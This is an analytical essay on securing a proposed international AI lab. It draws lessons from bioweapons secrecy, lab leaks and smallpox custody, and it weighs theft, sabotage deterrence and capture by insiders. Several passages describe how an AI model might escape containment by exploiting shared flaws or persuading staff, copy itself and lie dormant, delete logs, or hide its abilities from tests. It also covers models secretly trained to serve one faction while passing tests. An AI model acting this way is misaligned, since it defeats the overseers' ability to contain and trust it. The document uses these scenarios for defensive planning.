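The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it created no inspectorate. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that the Soviet Union signed the treaty but did not believe the Americans would really stop. In 1973 and 1974, Soviet leaders set up and funded an organisation later known as Biopreparat, which developed and produced weapons behind a front of civilian biotechnology.

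Davis estimates that Biopreparat employed at least 50,000 people at its peak. It had 52 sites, though some were only workshops or garages. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. The defence ministry's own biological facilities probably employed another 15,000 people. At least nine sites in the whole system could each produce hundreds of tons of pathogens. Missiles that could carry plague were ready before 1985.

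The programme stayed hidden partly because the Soviet Union guarded it even more closely than its nuclear weapons, and partly because Western governments had largely stopped looking. After 1972 they closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the specialists who might have recognised the signs. Davis recalls that in 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

Biopreparat's secrecy lasted about 16 years, until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Soviet leaders continued the deception. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal Kremlin papers from the following months. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict years of Soviet statements that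 the country had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down.

In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested to Moscow. The official responsible for military industry then sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a memo about the programme that Hoffman describes as very selective. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another and to Gorbachev. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. In 1992 a second senior defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who had been Biopreparat's senior deputy director, gave a fuller account. He took the name Ken Alibek, and in his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says that the Soviet Union had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. Davis wrote in 1999 that Western experts had still not been able to visit the defence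 ministry's sites.

Biopreparat is in some ways better evidence than the Manhattan Project for the claim by Hausenloy and colleagues that secrets can be kept. It kept tens of thousands of people quiet for much longer, and in peacetime. But it operated in a police state, which could punish staff who talked and stop most of them from travelling. A joint lab with staff from democracies would not have these powers.

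The Soviet case also suggests how a member could evade MAGIC's ban on large training runs elsewhere. It could hide forbidden training among the ordinary work of commercial data centres, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons research among vaccines and medicines. Large data centres are probably easier to spot than fermenters, but outsiders would still have to work out what the chips were doing. Inspectors might learn more from one disaffected scientist than from satellites, so a treaty that banned secret training would benefit from a safe way for scientists to report violations.

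### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

Anthrax is a bacterial disease that mainly affects grazing animals. The bacteria form tough spores, which can infect people through the skin, when eaten or, most dangerously, when inhaled. The disease does not normally spread from person to person.

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic struck Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States. They attributed 79 of the 96 cases, including all 64 deaths, to eating infected meat, and the other 17 to skin contact. Some of the American scientists who heard them, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

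Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues could investigate in Sverdlovsk only in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) explains how they reconstructed the epidemic although the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. They compared a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government had used to compensate families, with gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies. They also interviewed survivors and bereaved relatives. This gave them details of 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

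They then worked out where patients had spent their days in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients, including some survivors. Of these, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived in it. Five patients who normally lived and worked elsewhere had attended a military reserve course at a base inside the strip. The course began on Monday, April 2, so they could not have breathed in the spores there before then.

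Weather records from the city's airport show that the wind blew along this strip for most of April 2, but came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. The first patient fell ill on April 4. Sheep and cattle also died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from Compound 19. Bad meat could not explain this pattern, and Meselson and colleagues concluded that the facility had released a cloud of spores during the day on April 2. They estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and almost a gram of spores.

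Investigators could not find out what had gone wrong inside the facility. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* repeats an account in which workers removed a clogged exhaust filter and did not replace it, and the machines then ran for several hours without one. The number of deaths is also uncertain. Witnesses spoke of about 105, and one article gave a figure as high as a thousand. But the compensation list agreed closely with the other records that Meselson and colleagues found, which makes the highest figure hard to believe.

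The secrecy probably led to more deaths. Laboratory tests identified anthrax only on April 11, nine days after the release. In Meselson and colleagues' case table, 21 deaths occurred on or before that day. Health teams then gave antibiotics to patients' households, burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. The military took little or no part in this response. In fatal cases, the illness most often began nine or ten days after exposure, so if the staff of Compound 19 had noticed the leak and warned the city at once, doctors could have given antibiotics to many people downwind before they fell ill.

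In January 1990 the Soviet defence minister was still denying that there had been an accident at the site in Sverdlovsk. In May 1992, 13 years after the 1979 accident, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened, said that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible.

The host state of a joint AI lab might also want to hide a model's escape, especially if admitting it would reveal research that the other members had forbidden. Foreign staff at the lab would make this harder if the founding treaty let them report accidents directly to their own governments. Investigators would also have less evidence than at Sverdlovsk, where Meselson and colleagues could use graves, dead sheep and weather records that the KGB had not taken away. The only evidence of a model's escape might be the lab's own computer logs, which the host or the model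 could delete.

### The last known smallpox

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it until a campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicated it from nature in the late 1970s. Tucker's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* reports that 74 laboratories told WHO in 1975 that they held the virus. In 1980 WHO's member states urged every country to destroy its samples or send them to an approved centre. Since 1983 two repositories have been authorised to hold the virus, one run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other by a Russian state institute.

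The arrangement for the remaining smallpox stocks is probably the closest existing one to international control over something dangerous that can copy itself. A WHO committee must approve research on the live virus, and the results have to be published or summarised for all member states. But the American and Russian governments own the buildings, employ the scientists and guard the freezers. In 1994 Russia moved its collection from Moscow to Vector, a research centre in Siberia, without asking WHO. Alibek, the Biopreparat defector, said that Vector had helped turn smallpox into a weapon. If so, one of the two authorised collections is now in a laboratory that was part of the secret programme.

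The smallpox virus stayed under national control largely because the American and Soviet laboratories had served the eradication campaign and already held the largest collections. The American and Russian governments have since resisted calls to destroy their stocks, arguing that they need the virus to develop vaccines and drugs in case somebody else has kept some. In 2024 WHO's member states endorsed keeping it and plan to review the decision by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

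Ownership of the remaining smallpox virus samples is not fully settled. Some advocates of destroying them argue that the United States and Russia hold them in trust for the world. Tucker reports a 2007 survey of countries that had sent samples to the repositories. Of the seven that replied, one said it still owned what it had sent, and WHO described the ownership as uncertain. If such a country asked to send scientists to work with the virus, the repository would have to weigh the request against the added risk of an accident or theft. A joint AI lab could face the same dispute over a model it took over from a company in one country, so the lab's treaty should settle ownership at the start.

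WHO is supposed to inspect each repository every two years, but the intervals have sometimes been much longer. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Inspectors returned to Vector in November 2025. They visited the CDC in spring 2026 and found nothing that needed immediate correction, according to WHO (2026).

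WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection of the CDC in May 2017. The laboratory had closed for maintenance and staff had decontaminated it, so the inspectors could enter rooms that are hard to reach when live virus is in use. But they could not watch anybody at work, so they chose a video of staff moving a sample to watch instead. Two inspectors were allowed into the long-term store. Two people from the Russian repository observed the inspection, except for the inspectors' private discussions. The report concludes that the CDC met international standards, but states that the CDC remains responsible for safety and that WHO accepts no responsibility for it.

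Letting rivals observe each other's inspections would also suit AI, particularly if the United States and China kept separate laboratories under common rules. It could reassure each side about the other's procedures without giving it the other's model. But no inspection can show that a smallpox repository's staff have never taken a sample elsewhere. Scientists make more of the virus whenever they experiment with it, and a small frozen vial is easy to hide. Tucker concludes that even if the United States and Russia destroyed their stocks, no one could verify with reasonable confidence that none was left.

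Destroying the virus may not be enough, because scientists have published its genetic sequence. Tucker expected that skilled laboratories would soon be able to build the virus from synthetic DNA. WHO forbids other laboratories to hold more than 20% of the virus's genome but cannot enforce the rule. The published sequence is similar to a leaked algorithmic secret, because guarding or destroying the original no longer prevents other people from making their own.

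### Smallpox in Birmingham and Bethesda

The last person known to have died of smallpox caught it from a laboratory. Janet Parker was a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, where her studio was one floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and died a month later. Her mother caught a mild form and recovered. A British minister said that the laboratory did its research in association with WHO (Hansard, 1978).

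*Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (Shooter, 1980) could not establish whether the virus had reached Parker through the air, on equipment or through another person. The authorities prosecuted the university, which has always denied fault, and the court dismissed the case. In a review of a later book on the outbreak, Mortimer (2018) calls the laboratory's accommodation inadequate and its reasons for keeping the virus doubtful. He concludes that scientists personally invested in a line of research may misjudge its safety.

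In 1966 an outbreak of 73 smallpox cases had apparently begun with another photographer in the same Birmingham department. In 1973 two people died of smallpox from a London laboratory, and a public inquiry recommended stricter precautions. National advisers nevertheless recommended approving the Birmingham laboratory. A joint AI lab would probably have expert advisers too, and they might be as reluctant to close a colleague's project.

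A different failure came to light on July 1, 2014, at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Bethesda, Maryland. A scientist from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which used laboratories there, was clearing out a shared cold room before a move and found 12 cardboard boxes on a shelf. They contained 327 old glass vials, six of which were labelled as smallpox. According to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*, tests confirmed the presence of the virus's DNA.

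FDA (2016) dates the vials to between 1946 and 1964, before the building existed, so somebody must have moved them there, but nobody knows who. The agency did not make a full inventory in 1980, when countries were giving up their smallpox stocks, or in 2003, when stricter American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. No single person was responsible for the cold room. After the discovery, a manager broke the rules for transporting such material by carrying the box by hand to another building. The CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

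The United States had therefore kept smallpox outside the authorised repository for more than 30 years, apparently without knowing it. An AI lab could similarly lose track of copies of its models, because it saves many checkpoints and its staff change jobs. It would need one named person responsible for every storage system, and a search for forgotten copies whenever staff left or equipment moved.

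### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, infecting 22 people and killing five. Investigators compared the spores' genomes with those of known samples, a method described in Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy specimens*. In August 2008 the FBI named Bruce Ivins as the sole culprit. Ivins was a respected microbiologist who had worked for decades at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He had killed himself in July, so no court tested the case.

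In 2011 a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic tests were consistent with the spores coming from a flask that Ivins controlled, but the committee found this link less conclusive than the government had claimed. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's evidence, such as Ivins's working hours and emails, and did not clear him.

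If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider whose job was to protect people from anthrax. A lab that studies dangerous AI models to improve safety would give its staff similar access for similarly good reasons.

Tracing a leak could be even harder for AI. Small mutations in the spores helped investigators narrow the search, whereas exact copies of a model have no differences to compare. A lab could make tiny changes to each authorised copy so that a recovered one could be traced to its source. But this would help only if somebody found the stolen file, and a careful thief might alter it to remove the marks.

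### The record of high-containment laboratories

Laboratories at Biosafety Level 4 (BSL-4), the highest of four levels, handle pathogens that can kill and often have no vaccine or treatment. Their rooms are airtight and kept at lower pressure than the air outside, so that any leak draws air inwards, and filters clean the exhaust. In many, scientists wear sealed suits with their own air supply and go through a disinfectant shower on the way out.

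Much of the protection depends on small routines. At the CDC, WHO inspectors discussed how staff taped gloves to suits and repaired tears. They also followed up an earlier complaint that the air-hose connectors kept trapping gloves. Critical steps required two people. An isolation hospital was available for anyone who might have caught smallpox, although part of it was being renovated.

Containment still fails. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes, involving 51 pathogens, between 2000 and 2021. Eight of these incidents were fatal, and staff errors in following procedures contributed to 69.3% of the total. Of the escapes, 75% involved pathogens in the second most dangerous of four risk groups, and 6.6% involved pathogens in the most dangerous. The lower figure does not prove that BSL-4 laboratories, which have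 the highest level of containment, are safer per hour of work, because there are far fewer of them. One of the six known laboratory escapes of the SARS virus came from a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan.

Experience only partly protects laboratory workers from infection. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents in which laboratory work led to infection. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Six of the nine incidents involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which are much less dangerous than the agents in a BSL-4 laboratory.

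The published figures almost certainly leave out many cases. The global study's 309 incidents amount to about 14 a year. Canada, with about 0.5% of the world's population, had 1.5 a year in the Canadian study. The studies may have counted differently, but a gap this large suggests that most infections elsewhere never reach the scientific literature. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* explains that no existing list is complete, partly because case reports rely on laboratories to report their own mistakes. Secret programmes contribute the least to these lists. The totals also don't show how many people worked with each pathogen or for how long, so nobody can use them to calculate a reliable accident rate.

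*A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* reports that many experts consider the risk of an escape low where regulations are well developed and strongly enforced. They may be right, but this is hard to check without better reporting. AI companies have even less of a record to examine. A joint lab could start one by requiring staff to report every containment failure and near miss to all the lab's members, and by not punishing honest reports.

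### Could BSL-4 rules contain an AI model?

The BSL-4 model that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose for a joint AI lab is useful for routine work, where people cause most failures. But BSL-4 barriers are designed for organisms such as viruses, which can escape through a torn glove or a failed filter but cannot plan an escape or search for weaknesses.

Having several barriers therefore protects less against a capable AI model trying to get out than against chance failures. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on only one day in a billion. A model would not have to wait for that day. It might find one software flaw that all three barriers share, or persuade a member of staff to open them. The concern is not only theoretical, since AI companies have reportedly had difficulty containing some unreleased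 models. An AI lab should therefore hire people, and use other models, to attack its barriers continually, as well as checking that the barriers work.

An escaped AI model would also be harder to notice than an escaped pathogen. People who catch a laboratory pathogen usually fall ill, and smallpox was so rare by 1978 that one case in Birmingham caused international alarm. Health officials traced, isolated and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and only her mother caught the disease. A model could copy itself to an outside computer and do nothing noticeable for months. Investigators who found it could ask the computer's owner to shut it down, but they would have no equivalent of a vaccine to protect other machines and might not know how many copies existed.

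A model is easier to contain than a virus in one respect, because the draft SL5 standard caps outgoing data and a BSL-4 laboratory has no close equivalent. An insider can carry out a vial of virus in a pocket and grow more from it.

Biological laboratories' rules for what may leave the building do not transfer well to AI. A BSL-4 laboratory can use radiation or chemicals to kill the virus in a sample, so that other scientists can study it in an ordinary laboratory. No treatment can make an AI model's answers, programs and designs harmless while keeping them useful. Staff would have to judge whether each one is safe to release, which becomes harder as the outputs draw more on knowledge the staff lack.

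Biologists can also usually choose a biosafety level from what is already known about a pathogen, while AI developers may discover what a model can do only after training it. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* considers how the main American biosafety manual might apply to AI. When data are lacking, the manual advises more protection than may prove necessary. For pathogens this means better suits or ventilation, but the equivalent precautions for AI are less clear. One option would be to begin every large training run under the strictest containment and relax it only after testing. That would be expensive, and the tests would have to work even on a model that was hiding its abilities.

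## Is one shared facility easier to defend, or a better target?

Only two laboratories are authorised to hold the smallpox virus, partly because fewer collections mean fewer chances of an accident or theft. Centralisation would apply the same reasoning to AI by replacing several frontier projects with one. But the merged project would probably have a better model than any of the projects it replaced, which would make it a more tempting target for theft, whereas a large collection of smallpox is hardly more tempting than a few vials.

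### Better protection, stronger attacks

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note, the researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI projects. They begin with the security advantages. A merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would have more money for security than any single company, and would probably work closely enough with the American government to use its best defences.

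The merger would also lead a rival state to try harder to steal from the one project that mattered, and perhaps to start earlier, before the defences were ready. The number of weak points depends partly on the number of projects and partly on the number of people and buildings, so a merged project much larger than all its predecessors combined could have more weak points than they did.

If all cleared staff are equally likely to turn traitor, four labs with 500 each have, between them, the same chance of at least one traitor as a single lab with 2,000. But a traitor in the merged lab might reach the work of all four, unless compartmentalisation prevented it.

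Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that thieves would have a stronger motive, so the net effect on theft is unclear. It may depend on the thief, since better security would shut out many criminals and weaker states, but China already has great resources and skill, and a single project would give it even more reason to use them. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them.

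Critics reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that every extra project adds people who might leak secrets or spy. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the government could protect all the projects, or set a high standard and leave companies to meet it, which they would have enormous commercial reasons to do. They add that they are not security experts. Cost is an argument against their answer, because if one full-scale SL5 site costs billions of dollars, four would cost several times as much and compete for the same few specialists.

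Their analysis applies only partly to a joint lab. A government may be reluctant to lend its most secret defences to a facility that foreigners help to run. But if China were a co-owner, it would already have some access to the model and so less reason to break in.

### Four projects or one: a calculation

Merging several projects into one could make theft less likely even if the merged project attracted more dangerous attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that four separate projects each have a 5% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. A single project would be safer by this measure only if its own annual risk, under the heavier attacks it attracts, stayed below 18.5%, which is about 3.7 times the risk of each separate project.

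Real projects would not be equally secure. If three had a 2% risk of theft and the fourth a 15% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about 20%, which supports the critics' point about the weakest project. But bringing the fourth up to the standard of the others would cut that chance to about 8%. A government could therefore gain much of the security benefit without a merger, if it could make the weakest project improve.

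The projects' risks are also linked. AI companies buy chips from the same few makers and often use the same software, so one flaw might expose them all. If all four projects always failed together, the chance of at least one theft would be only 5%, and a merged project would need a lower risk than that to be safer. If each project's 5% risk instead included a 2% chance of a shared flaw that exposes all four, with the rest coming from its own weaknesses, the chance of at least one theft would be about 13.5%. Shared flaws weaken the case for merging on this measure, although they also mean that a thief who gets into one project may get into all of them.

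If the four projects stay separate, however, an intelligence agency that needs only one good model can study them all and concentrate on the easiest target. A merger removes the easier targets, which is probably its clearest advantage against a patient state.

### What each theft would lose

Counting thefts treats them all as equally bad. That makes sense if the danger is terrorists getting a model that can help them build a biological weapon, because any model with that ability would be enough. In a race between states, it also matters how far ahead the stolen model was.

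Suppose the four projects are three, four, five and six months ahead of a rival, while a merged project, with all their chips and researchers, would be 12 months ahead. If the merged project has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen, the average loss is 1.2 months of lead. With four separate projects, each at 5%, the average is about 0.85 months, counting only the best model stolen if there is more than one theft. The merged project would suffer fewer thefts but lose more on average. This result depends heavily on how much the merger speeds up the work. If the merged project were only eight months ahead, its average loss would be 0.8 months, slightly less than for the separate projects.

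A single theft would matter even more under MAGIC. Because frontier training would be banned everywhere else, the thief would have the only frontier model outside MAGIC, and no independent project could lawfully build a better one in response.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage needs separate treatment because even a strict limit on outgoing data doesn't stop it. A saboteur can corrupt a training run, cut the power or destroy the chips without taking anything out of the building.

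In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major states will disable any AI project that threatens them. They worry most about a project in which thousands of AI models do all the research and design their own successors, which might quickly produce a system far more capable than people. A rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded.

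Rival states could begin with spying, then secretly tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power stations, and finally fire missiles at the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of such attacks to discourage states from starting the most dangerous projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without risking its own destruction.

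A single large facility is the clearest target for this kind of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* criticises plans for an American AI project in a desert compound because satellites could easily see the site and a rival could strike first. It treats an international "CERN for AI" as a less-discussed version of the same bid for monopoly. Burying the computers would not solve the problem. Construction could take three to five times as long as usual, and the total cost could rise to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling and later expansion would be difficult, and insiders and hackers could still get at the machines.

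MAIM also conflicts with SL5. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that each can still stop the others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that such a stand-off is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. An SL5 lab would try to block both the spying and the sabotage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

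Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. A lab that made theft nearly impossible might therefore face a greater risk of bombing. It could reduce that risk by letting outsiders check what it was training, though inspections would create security risks of their own.

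### Would the threats work?

Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A rival may also misjudge what a model can do, or fail to discover a hidden data centre. Sabotage could also start a larger war. The United States said in 2018 that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that it was safer to leave an American project alone.

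The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state for long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch a model's progress closely during training and can restore a copy saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the simulated crises that MIRI's author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development in both countries but didn't stop it.

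These doubts are less reassuring for a joint lab than for a country with several AI companies. Wildeford and Delaney, like MIRI, rely partly on work being able to continue at other sites, and MAGIC would have none. If it also kept every saved copy of its models in the same building, an attacker could destroy years of research in one strike.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to their critics that MAIM does not depend on punishing an attacker afterwards, because states would disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. They also think vague limits can deter attacks. The United States has never said exactly what kind of cyberattack on its power grid would bring a military response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. They quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so the threat gives it little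 reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state by forcing it to spend heavily on protection.

MIRI mainly questions whether the threats would produce a stable stand-off, but it agrees that states cannot be expected to do nothing while a rival develops AI without limits. That agreement matters more to the people guarding a joint lab, because failed deterrence could still end with an attack on their building.

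### Does membership remove the motive?

One way to reduce the risk of attack is to make the likely attackers members. A government with its own scientists in the lab would not have to guess what the lab was doing, and it could lose its share of the benefits if it attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* is compatible with this approach. It suggests off-switches under joint control, and expresses hope that states might together supervise slow progress towards superintelligence once tensions have eased.

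The version of MacAskill's plan published by Forethought would give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. If one country could use them alone, it could stop a training run it feared without resorting to a cyberattack or missiles. But a criminal who gained control of one government's switch could then halt the whole project, and any member could threaten to do so whenever it wanted a concession. Requiring several countries to agree would reduce these dangers, but an outvoted member that feared a training run would still have a reason to sabotage it.

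A shared lab cannot use membership to satisfy countries that stay outside it, as China might under MacAskill's and Belfield's plans. Even if both superpowers joined, Russia might see the lab as two rivals dividing the world between them. The lab cannot count on friendly outsiders either. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would be gravely worried by a project that might lose control of its AI.

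A member country might also have a reason to sabotage the lab from within. If it were secretly building its own model, every delay at the joint lab would help it catch up. Its citizens on the staff could introduce small faults into the code, and colleagues might mistake the effects for the ordinary failures of a large training run. Shared ownership probably protects the lab better against open attack than against sabotage. An open attack would be much riskier for anyone to attempt, because it could kill scientists from many countries and anger all their governments at once.

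### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed close enough to damage a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

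The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage, according to an AWS statement in Fortune (2026). The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that about 60 AWS services failed or ran badly. The outages affected banking, payments and other businesses. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes another reported strike in Bahrain around April 1, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies.

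AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a fire or flood in one zone should not affect the others. In the UAE, the March strikes knocked out two of the three zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in one of those zones. In Bahrain, damage to several zones had effectively taken the whole region offline. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

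The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The strikes show how vulnerable data centres are, but given that motive they are not an example of MAIM, in which a state attacks a project because of the AI it is building. They also cast doubt on how well a politically neutral site, which MAGIC's designers want, would protect a joint lab. Iran hit buildings in the Gulf partly because of who owned them, so a joint lab could also become a target in a war that did not involve its host.

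Backups saved most customers' data but could not replace the lost computers. More than six months after the first strikes, AWS was still working on new infrastructure and had given no date for restoring full service. A joint lab could store copies of its model abroad cheaply, but it would struggle to find thousands of spare AI chips while companies were competing for all they could get. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. These would protect against drones, but an underground site for frontier training would face the costs and delays described in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

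### One site or several?

Some strategists at RAND would rather make AI development harder to disrupt than rely on threats of sabotage. Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A resilient joint lab would be able to keep working after losing a building, which a single authority could achieve by running several sites.

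| Arrangement | Theft | Sabotage or war | Seizure by a host state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, with no copies elsewhere | One target | One attack can end the project | The host gets the only model and all the chips |
| One working site, with encrypted backups abroad | One place where the weights are ever unencrypted | The model survives, but work stops until new chips are ready | The host gets the chips and perhaps the model, but the others keep a copy |
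| Several working sites | Several targets | Work continues with fewer chips | Each host can take only its own chips, but perhaps the whole model |

Adding sites reduces the risk from sabotage but increases the risk of theft. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a year, and a separate 5% chance of being disabled by an attack. With one site, both risks are 5%. With three independent working sites, each holding a copy of the model, the chance that attacks disable all three falls to 1 in 8,000, but the chance of at least one theft rises to about 14%.

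The figure of 1 in 8,000 is too optimistic for a war, when one enemy may attack every site in the same week. The zones in each AWS region are no more than about 100 kilometres apart, which is far enough that one fire wouldn't reach them all, but a single fleet of drones could. A joint lab would have to put its sites in different parts of the world, preferably in countries unlikely to be drawn into the same war.

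Encrypted backups avoid much of this conflict, because a lab with a split key could store copies in many places without giving thieves more places to find usable weights. The key would have to survive too, but under MacAskill's six-of-nine rule, three founders could lose their shares in a war and the other six could still decrypt the model. The lab would also have to test its backups by occasionally restoring a model, which would mean briefly decrypting it somewhere secure.

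Several working sites would be much less convenient. The SL5 draft limits links between enclaves, which makes it hard to train one large model across sites, so the authority would probably have to give each site its own job. One could train new models while others ran finished ones, as in RAND's simpler design for inference centres. This would protect services that members relied on, but an attack on the training site would still stop the research. Each site could instead train its own smaller model. The research would then survive the loss of any one site, but the lab would give up some of the advantage of pooling its chips.

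The authority would also need a reliable link to every site, at least for messages and permissions. If the chips needed the authority's approval every day, an enemy could shut down a site by cutting the cable. But if a site could run for a month without approval, its host state could cut the cable and have the model to itself for that month. Several independent routes, including satellites, would make a deliberate cut harder, and the founding treaty could set how long a site could run without approval. Members that feared foreign attack would want a longer period than those that distrusted the host.

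The damage from losing a host country would depend on how much of the computing power it held. MacAskill would put half in the United States. If the other eight founders divided the rest equally, each would have about 6%, and the project could survive the departure of any one of them. If the United States left, the project would lose half its capacity and might have to end any training run that needed more than the remaining half. A more even division would make the project less dependent on one country. The 1946 American plan to spread nuclear plants among nations was meant to reduce dependence in the same way. But a more even division would also require many more countries to find the power, guards and specialists for a site that could withstand a major state.

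## Could the institution become a centre of power in its own right?

Even if a joint lab prevented all theft, the wrong people could still end up controlling it. The host state could seize the building with troops. A faction could take control from inside, whether a group of member governments, a few senior officials, or engineers who train the model to obey them. Or the institution as a whole could gain such a lead in AI that it no longer had to obey the governments that founded it.

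A takeover by insiders would be harder to notice than a seizure by soldiers, which everyone would see. Members might discover it only after the model was already being used to serve someone else's interests, and an institution that was escaping their control might at first just look successful.

### What sole possession changes

A government that seized one of several leading AI companies would still face others with similar models. If it seized a lab with a worldwide monopoly, nobody outside would have a comparable model to resist it with.

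Insiders who capture the institution can also hide it more easily when it has no rivals. Engineers might train a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in tests, which Hadshar and Davidson call a secret loyalty in their Forethought note on merging Western AGI projects. They point out that competing companies have the expertise to discover such misconduct and a reason to expose it, a check that a single project lacks. A single project also doesn't need to sell its best models to compete, so the people running it could keep the strongest for themselves. In the American-led merger they consider, the project would also work so closely with the US government that neither would be much of a check on the other.

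A single project could adopt rules to make up for the missing competition, but Hadshar and Davidson warn that its leaders could drop them more easily, because the rules would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". They ask what would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to answering this.

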